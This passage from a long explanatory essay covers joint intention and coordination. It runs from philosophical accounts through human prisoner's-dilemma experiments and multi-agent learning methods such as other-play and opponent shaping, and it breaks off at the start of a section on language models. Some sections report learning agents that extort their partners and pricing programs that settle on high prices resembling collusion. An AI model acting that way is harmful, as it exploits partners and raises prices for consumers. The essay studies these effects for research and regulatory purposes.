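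Gilbert argues that people who walk together have made a joint commitment. Each shows the other that they are ready to pursue the goal together as a single body, and their commitments take effect at the same moment. From then on, neither can withdraw without the other's agreement, and each owes it to the other to do their part. A brief exchange is enough to create this commitment, as when Jack asks whether he may join Sue and she says she would like some company.

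Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but thinks these are mostly ordinary moral ones that arise when people reassure or rely on each other. He also describes shared activities that seem to involve no such obligations. Two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand might sing together after telling each other that neither is obliged to continue. An audience may break into applause without any assurances beforehand. If these are cases of acting together, joint commitment is common but not essential.

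For Gold and Sugden, an intention is collective if it results from team reasoning. In the simplest version, a player belongs to a group, and it is common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, that they all want it to do as well as possible, and that one particular plan is best for it. From these premises, she concludes that she should carry out her part of the plan.

Two players in Hi-Lo can both choose High with either individual or collective intentions. Their intentions are individual if each player chooses High because they think the other is equally likely to choose either option, and collective if both identify with the pair and choose High as their part of its best plan.

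### Is a best reply enough?

Gold and Sugden object that players in any Nash equilibrium seem to meet the central conditions of Bratman's account. In a hawk-dove game, for example, one player intends the outcome in which she plays hawk and the other player plays dove. She believes that this will happen partly because he intends to play dove, and that he intends this partly because he expects her to play hawk. He can describe the outcome in the same way. Their intentions seem to interlock, even though nothing about the situation is cooperative.

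Bratman replies that believing something will happen is different from intending it. A person who intends an outcome looks for ways to bring it about and rejects plans that would prevent it. The stranger on Fifth Avenue may expect the others to keep walking while hoping for a chance to get in their way. He adjusts his steps to theirs but doesn't intend for them all to walk down the street together. Similarly, the dove expects the hawk to take everything but would stop her if he could.

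This reply deals well with Hawk-Dove but less well with games in which both players want the same result. In those games, a player who simply gives the best reply can come close to having a shared intention. A player at the two doors wants to match, so she will look for ways to match and avoid anything that would prevent it. She would also help her partner find the right door. She may differ from Bratman's walkers only in not caring how he gets there. If she would be just as happy for somebody to push him through the door, her intention does not interlock with his.

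Gold and Sugden also criticise how Bratman's earlier work excludes cases like Hawk-Dove. It requires people to help each other and respond to each other as they act, as two singers do in a duet. Gold and Sugden find this requirement intuitively clear but say that he doesn't analyse how such responsiveness works, so he relies on an understanding of cooperation that his account was supposed to provide. Their own account avoids this problem, but it makes the difference depend on reasoning that may not show in behaviour. They also suggest that the two accounts could be combined, with Bratman's describing how people commit themselves to a joint activity and team reasoning describing how they then choose their parts in it.

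### Learners, drivers and forgiving partners

The accounts differ on whether cooperation is intended in three pairs of players who all coordinate successfully. Two reinforcement learners repeat actions that have been rewarded, and their choices always match. Two drivers approach each other and both keep right. Two partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stop cooperating after one defects by mistake, then resume.

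| | Working definition | Bratman | Gilbert | Gold and Sugden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who always match | No | No | No | No |
| Drivers who keep right | Yes, unless they act from habit | Usually no | No | Only if they reason as a team |
| Partners who resume cooperation | Yes, if each resumes because she expects the other to | Only if each also intends that they succeed together | Only if they have made a joint commitment | Only if they reason as a team |

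The learners fail on every account because neither has any expectation about the other. They could match a million times without this changing.

A driver who keeps right because she expects oncoming cars to do so, and who would keep left in London, meets the working definition, even with the added condition that she wants the other driver to do his part. But she and an oncoming driver are much like Bratman's stranger and the friends. Each wants to get past safely and need not care about anything they do together. They have not shown each other that they are ready to act as one body, so they have no joint commitment like Jack and Sue's. A driver may well shout at someone on the wrong side of the road, but the law and the danger are enough to justify that.

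Drivers can use team reasoning to choose a side of the road, but they seldom need to. If only two cars existed, keeping left would be as good as keeping right, so no single plan would be best and the four premises would not lead to a conclusion. Keeping right becomes the best plan because other drivers keep right. The two drivers could then reason as a team, but knowing what other people do already gives each of them sufficient reason to keep right.

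The partners in the dilemma are the hardest to classify. Each might follow a rule such as "defect for two rounds after a mistake, then cooperate", and treat the other's behaviour as a fact she must adapt to. This would satisfy the working definition if each cooperates again because she expects the other to. Gold and Sugden explain that Bratman distinguishes "pre-packaged cooperation", in which people settle their roles in advance and carry them out without further interaction, from activities in which they respond to each other as they go. Partners who try to work out what went wrong, and would adjust their plans to save the relationship, are closer to the second kind.

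For Gilbert, it would matter whether a player whose partner stops cooperating could complain of being let down, and not only of losing points. Partners who can talk may have given each other the right to make that complaint. It is less clear whether players who communicate only through their moves can give each other this right, since a long run of cooperation might express a willingness to act together or just result from good guesses about each other's strategies.

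Repetition can also help people reason as a team. In Sugden's version of team reasoning, a player does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden suggest that experience can provide this assurance. If people in a town regularly give directions to strangers, a newcomer may take the practice as evidence that they think of themselves as a group, although they may instead be helping out of habit or to protect their reputations. She still has to decide whether to reason as a member of the group herself.

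### Four tests of behaviour

Experimenters can't observe a shared intention directly, but they can change the situation and see whether the players still coordinate. Four changes are especially useful, though each can rule out only some explanations.

An experimenter can begin by changing how the partner behaves. As with the doors earlier, she warns a player that the partner is about to switch and sees whether the player switches too. She should give the warning before the player has lost anything, because after some losses even a player with no expectations about the partner may switch.

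A reinforcement learner ignores the warning and adapts slowly. If its partner moves to Door 2 for good after ten matches at Door 1, the simple learner described earlier takes about 42 rounds on average before it is equally likely to choose either door. An experimenter who waits until the partner has moved and then looks only at the final result could mistake this gradual adjustment for a change of expectation. (Economists use a related test on pricing algorithms, forcing one program to cut its price and watching how its rival responds.)

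A player who responds to the warning shows that she acts on an expectation, as the working definition requires. But her response doesn't show whether she sees herself as part of a team, because someone who only wants her own prize would move to Door 2 just as quickly.

Another test is to announce that the next round is the last. This makes no difference in the door example, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates only to protect later payoffs will now defect. The students whom Duffy and colleagues paired with a computer playing grim trigger passed a weaker form of this test, since far fewer cooperated when another round was unlikely.

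People who stop cooperating in the last round may have intended to cooperate until then. Those who continue are harder to interpret because they might be kind, confused, acting from habit or reasoning as a team. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 percent of people typically cooperate in experiments with anonymous, unrepeated prisoner's dilemmas, and they regard this as possible evidence of team reasoning. In Dal Bó's experiment, where participants had practised with several partners, the rate was about 10 percent. At least some cooperation when no rounds remain therefore seems to fade with experience, which fits confusion or habit better than a settled way of reasoning.

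Swapping the partner tests whether a pair's success depends on something private to them. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that had to invent their own signals. In each round, a sender saw a red or green light and sent a signal to a receiver in a separate room, and the receiver then opened or closed a switch. Each colour had one right action, and both agents gained 1 point if the receiver chose it and lost 1 point otherwise. The sender never saw what the receiver did, the receiver never saw the light, and neither knew in advance which action went with which colour. Each agent played both roles over many rounds.

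After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward. But on average, the receiver's response to a signal matched what the sender would have done if it had received that signal only 49 percent of the time. Their responses nearly always matched in about 40 percent of the 1,000 simulations and almost never matched in another 40 percent.

Two agents can succeed without agreeing because each may send signals in one code and read them in another. Suppose agent A sends "x" for red, and agent B has learned to respond with the action for red. When they switch roles, B sends "y" for red, and A has learned to respond correctly. Every round succeeds, but if A received its own signal "x", it would choose the action for green.

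A third agent makes this impossible if all three interact. C has to interpret signals from both A and B but can read only one code, so A and B must send the same one. B and C must also send the same code because A has to read them both. All three therefore send and read a single code. In the simulations, three agents that met freely earned an average of 0.99 points per round and read the signals in the same way 98 percent of the time.

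The private codes caused trouble when partners changed. When a third agent joined pairs that had already learned to coordinate, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, so about one signal in ten still led to the wrong action. Three agents did worse if two of them had not been allowed to interact at first. The average reward was 0.99 while those two were kept apart and 0.71 after they began to meet. Kondylidis and colleagues attribute these failures to the misaligned codes. The learning rule may also have contributed, because the agents had stopped deliberately experimenting long before the new partners appeared.

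The agents' perfect record with their first partners therefore did not show that they understood the signals in the same way. People may be in a similar position without noticing, as Alice and Bob were when they kept meeting in the bar for different reasons. Failing with a new partner doesn't show that the original cooperation was unintended, though. Chris and Pat may take turns at the opera and the truck rally because each expects the other to, and a stranger would not know whose turn it was. Succeeding with a new partner doesn't prove intention either, since a driver who keeps right entirely from habit can pass thousands of strangers safely.

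Relabelling the options can show what a player's choice depends on. Suppose two players have been coordinating by pressing a button marked with a star, which is on the left of both their screens. The experimenter then moves the star to the right-hand button. A player who presses left out of habit will keep pressing left, while one who follows the star will switch to the right. But two thoughtful players who intend to cooperate may also choose different buttons, because one expects them both to follow the star and the other expects them both to stay on the left. This is Goyal and Janssen's problem of how to continue a precedent.

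The experimenter could instead replace the star with a moon, leave the button where it is, and tell both players that only the picture has changed. Players who rely on each other's expectations should still coordinate easily, while a program that has learned to respond only to the star will have no learned response to the moon. But a player who always presses the left button would also pass this test, as would a program trained on many different pictures. Relabelling is therefore more useful for detecting a narrow habit than for showing that players intend to cooperate.

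### Accidents in the prisoner's dilemma

Experiments with random errors come closer to separating a partner's plan from his behaviour. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed one intended move in eight. After each round, there was a seven-in-eight chance of another. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one, so any defection could have been an accident. Researchers can also learn more about people's strategies from such errors, because even two people who always mean to cooperate have to respond to accidental defections.

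A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave her partner 3 to 8 points, depending on the version of the game. In the three versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent in the fourth. They were also patient in those three versions, cooperating 63 to 77 percent of the time in the round after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors.

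A simple calculation shows why one defection might not be enough to end cooperation. Suppose a player is 90 percent sure that her partner means to cooperate in every round, and thinks that otherwise he means to defect in every round. After one defection, the chance that he meant to cooperate is

(0.9 × 1/8) / (0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8) = 0.56.

After two defections in a row, it falls to 0.16. A player who reasons this way would overlook the first defection and respond to the second. Many participants seemed to use strategies that waited for two or three defections before responding, but the exact strategies are uncertain. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* and found that a strategy they call "Payback" accounts for most of the evidence that had seemed to support tit-for-tat. Payback resembles tit-for-tat but can be part of an equilibrium.

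Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, then let players see both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer had carried out. They compared this version with games without errors and with games in which players saw only the moves carried out. The table shows how often people chose to cooperate in the last four games of each session.

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intended moves hidden | Errors, intended moves visible | No errors |
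|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Seeing the intended moves brought cooperation back to roughly the level in games without errors. In the first row, where the benefit is 3 points, some of the increase may have come from a change in incentives, because cooperation can be an equilibrium only if intended moves are visible. When the benefit is 8 points, cooperation is an equilibrium in both versions, so the rise from 59 to 75 percent is better evidence that knowing what a partner meant to do helps people cooperate.

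When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, people's next choices matched the intended move 82 percent of the time. A learner that responds only to its own payoffs could not do this, because those payoffs depend on the partner's actual move. People seem to have used the intended move to predict what their partner would do next, as we would expect from the working definition.

Some people also took into account what their partner actually did. When the benefit of cooperation was low, an estimated 15 percent followed a strategy of holding an accidental defection against a partner who had meant to cooperate. About 19 percent followed a strategy of excusing a partner who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident when the benefit was high. Rand and colleagues found no sign that people learned to ignore accidents as they gained experience.

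In these experiments, an "intention" is only the choice a player entered before the computer could reverse it. Her partner doesn't learn why she chose it, and she may have chosen it from habit. A self-interested player also has good reason to respond to intended moves, because the best equilibrium can involve strategies that ignore accidents. The results support the claim that people respond to each other's plans, but they don't show that the players share a plan in Bratman's sense or reason as a team.

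People take some account of intentions even in one-shot games, where doing so can't benefit them. Rand and colleagues cite an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine in which 59 percent of people rewarded a partner whose good intention had led to a good result, compared with 28 percent when the result was bad. Rand and colleagues think people may learn to judge intentions in repeated dealings and then apply the same rule in one-shot games. If so, paying attention to a partner's intentions may itself be partly a habit.

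## What do agents trained together learn about coordinating?

Many programs learn a game through self-play, in which one learning agent controls both players and improves their strategies over millions of rounds. Such programs play chess, Go and poker better than any person. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and it doesn't matter which of several optimal strategies a program finds, because each does equally well against an optimal opponent. In a coordination game, the choice of strategy matters a great deal. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from the same run never collide, but robots from different runs collide half the time.

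Over millions of training rounds, a robot and its partner establish a convention of swerving left. When the robot meets a stranger, it is playing a one-shot game, so swerving left is a guess, and the training has not made that guess more likely to succeed.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes the regularities learned through self-play as conventions in Lewis's sense. That description fits the training, because the robot would have learned to swerve right if its partner had favoured the right. It fits the trained robot less well, because if its strategy stays fixed, it will swerve left even when every oncoming robot swerves right, which is a habit under the working definition.

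Agents with this problem can still score highly with their training partners, so researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also uses cross-play scores to identify conventions, treating two strategies as compatible if they earn a high joint payoff.

### Ten levers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how designers should train agents that will meet only once and cannot adjust to each other beforehand. The designers can agree on a training method but not on names for the options.

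In one simple game, two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and can't be told apart, while the tenth is worth 0.9. If both agents pull one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both pull the tenth, they score 0.9 every time, about eight times as much. The tenth lever is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is more than about 11 percent likely to pull it.

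Self-play never finds this answer, because an agent that trains with itself can match on any lever and so learns to pull one of the nine that earn 1. In the experiment, such agents got the maximum score in training but failed completely when paired with agents from other training runs.

As in the earlier game with two tens and a nine, a team reasoner, unlike a level-k reasoner, would choose the distinct option. Hu and colleagues had tried training methods based on level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies in a more complex game, but none did well in cross-play. They remark that in hindsight the lever game explains why.

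### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes self-play so that an agent can't profit from arbitrary names. In the lever game it works like this:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling the options that leave the game unchanged. The nine equal levers can trade names freely, but the tenth must keep its own.
2. Before each training episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent. The lever that one agent knows as number 4 may be number 7 for the other.
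3. The agents play, and the program adjusts their strategies according to what they earn, as in ordinary self-play.
4. Over many episodes, "always pull number 4" succeeds only one time in nine, while the tenth lever pays 0.9 every time. The agents learn to pull the tenth.

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average payoff when the agents use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂), while other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ. The other-play objective gives the agents a practical reason to follow the kind of strategy that Haller and Crawford called attainable.

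The method's main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and try to play cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so experienced partners use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. One self-play agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

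Swapping the colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour permutations as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network's design and random starting point. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which encouraged them to rely on what hints literally reveal.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
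|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, although the agents differed enormously in how well they could play with others.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. The trial was small and the players were not experts, but it also showed a weakness in cross-play as a test. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people. Agents from nearly identical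 programs may share quirks that other partners lack. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore proposes a harder test, pairing agents whose designers implemented the same method differently.

### Repeat or switch?

Other-play works in the lever game because only one lever is distinct. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can fail when agents play a second round. Their game has two levers and two rounds. Both agents gain 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and before the second round each sees what the other did in the first.

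Two strategies are optimal under other-play. Both choose at random in the first round, and again in the second if the first was a mismatch. After a match, one strategy repeats the same lever and the other switches to the lever that neither agent used. Relabelling can't remove this ambiguity, because each agent's labels stay the same for the whole episode and "the lever we both pulled" refers to the same lever under any labels. Agents trained with other-play therefore face Goyal and Janssen's "stay or take turns" problem.

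Two agents that both repeat, or both switch, earn 0 on average in the first round and 1/2 in the second, because half the time they matched in the first round and can match again. If one repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a mismatch, so they average −1/2 in the second round. In the experiments, training produced both strategies about equally often. Two agents from separate runs should therefore average about 0, no more than they would earn by tossing coins in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between plain other-play's two scores in Hanabi.

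Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several agents with other-play, computes a number for each, and keeps the agent with the highest number. To compute the number, the designer rewrites the histories the agent produces so that labels don't affect the result, then feeds them to a neural network with fixed random settings. Designers who use the same network tend to keep the same strategy. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it.

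Treutlein and colleagues also consider the tie-break unsatisfactory, because the designers have to share an arbitrary network, which is the kind of prior arrangement they were supposed to do without. A shared preference for simple rules would be less arbitrary and would favour repeating. But sometimes a tie-break isn't what the players need. In another of their games, one agent has an extra task in a later round, which makes the two agents distinguishable. After a mismatch, an optimal pair has one particular agent move, but the extra task gives no reason to pick one agent over the other. Treutlein and colleagues think sensible strangers would choose at random instead. They propose letting designers share general ideas but not code or random settings, and admit that the line between the two is vague.

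### Learning which differences matter

Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it does not cover conventions that are arbitrary for other reasons. For example, two ways of cooperating may earn the same total reward but pass through different situations, so that no relabelling of the rules turns one into the other. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) lets agents discover a wider class of relabellings. Each agent first trains a pool of self-play strategies. It then searches for ways to relabel actions and observations that turn one successful strategy into another, and runs other-play with the relabellings it found.

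In Hanabi, five separately trained agents using a standard method averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Giving them all 120 colour permutations raised this to 8.61, and letting each find its own 11 relabellings raised it to 21.64. Their scores with training partners stayed near 24 throughout. (The starting method differed from Hu and colleagues', so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.)

The results were less impressive in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks fill orders in a shared kitchen. The cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with training partners fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed partly because the agents played much worse with the partners they knew.

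The method also gives agents no way to choose between repeating and switching. With three levers and two rounds, there is only one best plan and separately trained agents find it, but Muglich and colleagues report that the method still fails with two levers.

A simpler approach rewards agents during training for keeping their choices varied. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that a large enough reward leads an idealised learning process to the same strategies from any starting point, which makes separate runs fully compatible. It also reports a record cross-play score in Hanabi between agents with different random starting points. However, compatible strategies may still be poor, and the paper gives examples where the method can't reach the best strategy.

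### Using what the partner does

An agent that can observe its partner during the game doesn't need to have trained with it to coordinate. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) had agents play two rounds of a game with ten levers of equal payoff. Each partner pulled the same lever in both rounds. In training, each agent met only five partners, who together used five of the levers. An ordinary agent learned to follow any of the five and earned 1.2, from a one-in-five chance of matching in the first round and a certain match in the second. When later paired with partners covering all ten levers, it earned 0.6, because it didn't know how to follow a partner to an unfamiliar lever.

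Hammond and colleagues then relabelled the levers at random in each training episode, so that the five partners seemed to use all ten. The new agent earned 1.1 in both training and the test. It earned a little less in the first round but learned the more useful strategy of choosing the lever its partner had just chosen.

This works only because the partner keeps playing the same lever. The rule doesn't help two agents that both follow it establish a convention, because after a first-round mismatch they would swap levers and mismatch again. Two such agents would average only 0.2 over the two rounds.

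In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents have seven steps to consider five cards before each privately picks one, and they earn 1 if they pick the same card. The cards' position and colour are useless as clues. The researchers let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network was attending to. They combined this with other-play and trained each agent to direct its attention towards the objects its partner would attend to next. Over the seven steps, the agents' attention gradually settled on one card.

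These agents matched 87 percent of the time with their training partners and 82 percent of the time in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they hadn't trained with. Chance would give 20 percent. Ordinary self-play agents always matched in training but did no better than chance in cross-play. Agents trained with other-play alone stayed at chance with all partners, and rewarding varied choices didn't help in cross-play either.

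The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents trained with plain other-play couldn't see what their partners were doing. But seeing the partner's attention was not enough. The agents again performed at chance when the researchers removed the training that tied attention to objects, and went back to private conventions without other-play. The partners seem to need a visible signal, a way of reading it that doesn't depend on who trained them, and time to respond.

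In a foraging game where both agents had to load the same apple, the method scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for self-play. In Overcooked V2 it scored 132, compared with 125 for the best version of the varied-choice method, but that version's results varied too much to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. All the partners were programs trained by the same method, so it remains unknown whether people could use these signals.

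### Partners who learn from each other

In all these games the agents had the same goal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their interests partly conflict, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that two agents trained independently in it learned to defect. Early in training, neither agent's choices depend much on what the other does, so each earns more by defecting. Both stop cooperating before either can reward the other for cooperating.

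In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, to change this. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two strategies, and V₁ the first agent's total payoff. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though its partner were never going to change. A LOLA learner raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the adjustment its partner is about to make. That adjustment depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can gain by playing in a way that teaches its partner to cooperate. Pairs of LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat, to the researchers' surprise.

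LOLA assumes a particular rule for how the partner learns, and the assumption is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a 2022 successor, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, that does not model this rule. Model-Free Opponent Shaping treats a long series of the partner's adjustments as one larger game and learns which behaviour earns the most reward over the whole series. This requires one agent to learn slowly while the other learns fast.

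Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did without both requirements in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played 100-round dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated strategy. Each random strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

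Weis and colleagues traced the result in three stages. An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to identify its partner during a game and adopt the best reply, which made it exploitable. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the first agent while keeping the larger share. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate, and eventually both did.

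Cooperation required both a variety of partners and uncertainty about who they were. Agents trained only with other learners ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that were told who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner has no reason to learn from the partner's moves, so the partner can't use those moves to influence it. The games always lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider close enough to endless for their small networks. Agents able to count the rounds would have a reason to defect in the last one. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) continues this line of work by studying the learning rules themselves.

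Designers can also build in retaliation. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché consider people who each choose a learning algorithm to play on their behalf. Their "learning tit-for-tat" learns the strategy that maximises the players' combined payoff. It also uses its partner's moves to test whether the partner is learning the same thing, and punishes it for one episode if not. In experiments, these agents cooperated with each other. They also did well against an opponent designed to predict the test and defect whenever the defection would go unnoticed. That opponent cooperated, apparently because it came to expect punishment. As with the tie-breaking network, some of the coordination has to happen before the agents meet, because the designers must agree on what counts as the best joint result and on a class of algorithms for reaching it.

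### Do pricing programs punish?

Two competing firms that set prices face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that two simple learning programs could reach high prices without being told to, and attributed this to the programs learning to punish undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeats the experiment and disputes that explanation.

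The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit for every price in every situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so a program can in principle respond to a price cut. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations. In the replication, 1,024 pairs of programs trained for two million rounds each. Their prices averaged about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the one-shot equilibrium price (about 1.47) to the monopoly price (about 1.93).

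To find out what was keeping prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and then both returned to their earlier prices. This looks like a short punishment followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 98 percent both programs returned to their earlier prices, after about five rounds on average.

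But the same thing happened when they forced a program to raise its price. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price and then both returned to their earlier prices, as Epivent and Lambin had also found. A punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this alone doesn't show whether the programs were punishing each other. Stronger evidence is that in nine pairs out of ten, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. Those programs would have come back after any disturbance, so their return doesn't show that they were enforcing anything.

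The researchers ran two further tests of whether the supposed punishment deters undercutting. The one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as the punishment account predicts. But when the researchers calculated the best possible deviation against each program, it raised profits by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one pair at least one program could have gained by deviating. The trained programs also undercut an opponent that actually played grim trigger, and were then punished permanently.

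Changing partners had the largest effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired programs from separate runs, the rise in price above the one-shot level shrank by 80 percent. Calvano and colleagues had already seen profits collapse after such a swap and called the coordination "almost completely pair-specific". The high prices therefore resemble the private codes of self-play agents in Hanabi more than a strategy that each program could use with a new partner.

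Others have proposed explanations that don't involve punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports Abada and Lambin's view that the programs explore too little. It also distinguishes genuine collusion, which is sustained by reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the programs merely fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues have argued in later work that the collusion is genuine, partly because the prices depend on how much weight the programs give to the future. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also treats the collusion as genuine, and proposes to prevent it by detecting and dismantling the punishments.

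Q-learning can produce a strategy that punishes undercutting. The program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned win-stay-lose-shift through self-play, and in that market the strategy makes undercutting unprofitable. The dispute is therefore about what particular programs have learned. For the 15-price market, the evidence now favours the view that apparent cooperation is an artefact of learning together, since a program can still gain 17.5 percent by deviating despite the punishment. Forcing a price cut can't distinguish such an artefact from effective punishment unless researchers also search for more profitable deviations and test the program with a different partner.

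The difference matters to a regulator because a remedy that removes punishments may not lower prices if punishment isn't what keeps them high. Separating the programs would lower prices at first, but in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, programs that kept learning after they changed partners partly recovered their high profits over tens of thousands of rounds.

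## Do language models cooperate better over repeated rounds?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. A researcher can have one play a repeated game by putting the rules and the record of earlier rounds into a prompt and asking for the next choice. The agents in the previous section changed their strategies through training, but a language model usually isn't trained further during an experiment. It can respond to its partner's earlier choices only by using the record in the prompt, and if the researcher clears that record, the model retains nothing from the game. In the first round, it has only the rules and what it learned in training.

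### Matching in a single round

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders, and told the models that their partner was another language model. When they pooled the answers of seven larger models, the models did as well as people only on the Amsterdam questions.

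The table shows normalised coordination scores for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Random choice would score about 1. The gain is the score when people or models try to match minus the score when they simply pick an answer.

| | Pick | Coordinate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Llama, Amsterdam questions | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, Amsterdam questions | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
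| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Llama, Nottingham questions | 2.21 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, Nottingham questions | 1.99 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

The models' coordination scores are high mostly because the models already agree before they try to coordinate. People agree much less than the models when they simply pick, but improve far more when they need to match. If this gain measures what players achieve by trying, people did three to six times better than these models.

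Even a rule that takes no thought can produce a good score. Suppose a question has five options and a model always picks the first one listed. If each of the three orders starts with a different option, the model's 90 answers split 30, 30 and 30, which gives a normalised score of about 1.6. Aharon and colleagues found that the models did often pick the first option when nothing else determined their choice.

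Models and people differed most on three Nottingham questions. One offered five times of the week, and people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. In the third, people chose to win money, while the models most often chose to win chocolate.

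Models can also base their choices on patterns that people miss. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. This works as a focal point if both players spot it, but a person paired with such a model would probably choose 2000. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score on the Nottingham questions was 0.87 lower than for people alone.

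Raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The model often wrote an increasingly elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. When the prompt told it to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 at the high setting because the local football club won the league that year. With longer reasoning, a model can find more reasons an option might stand out, but the players still have to choose the same option.

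The models did better in a bargaining game with some conflict of interest. Two players sit at different squares on a board, and each privately assigns every disk on the board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 percent of that value. Pairs of people earned about 51 points together. Replacing one person with a language model raised the total to about 61. A simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player did better still, earning about 66 in one seat and 76 in the other. A larger version of GPT-oss earned more than a smaller one, but again extra reasoning made no clear difference.

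### Why copies of a model agree

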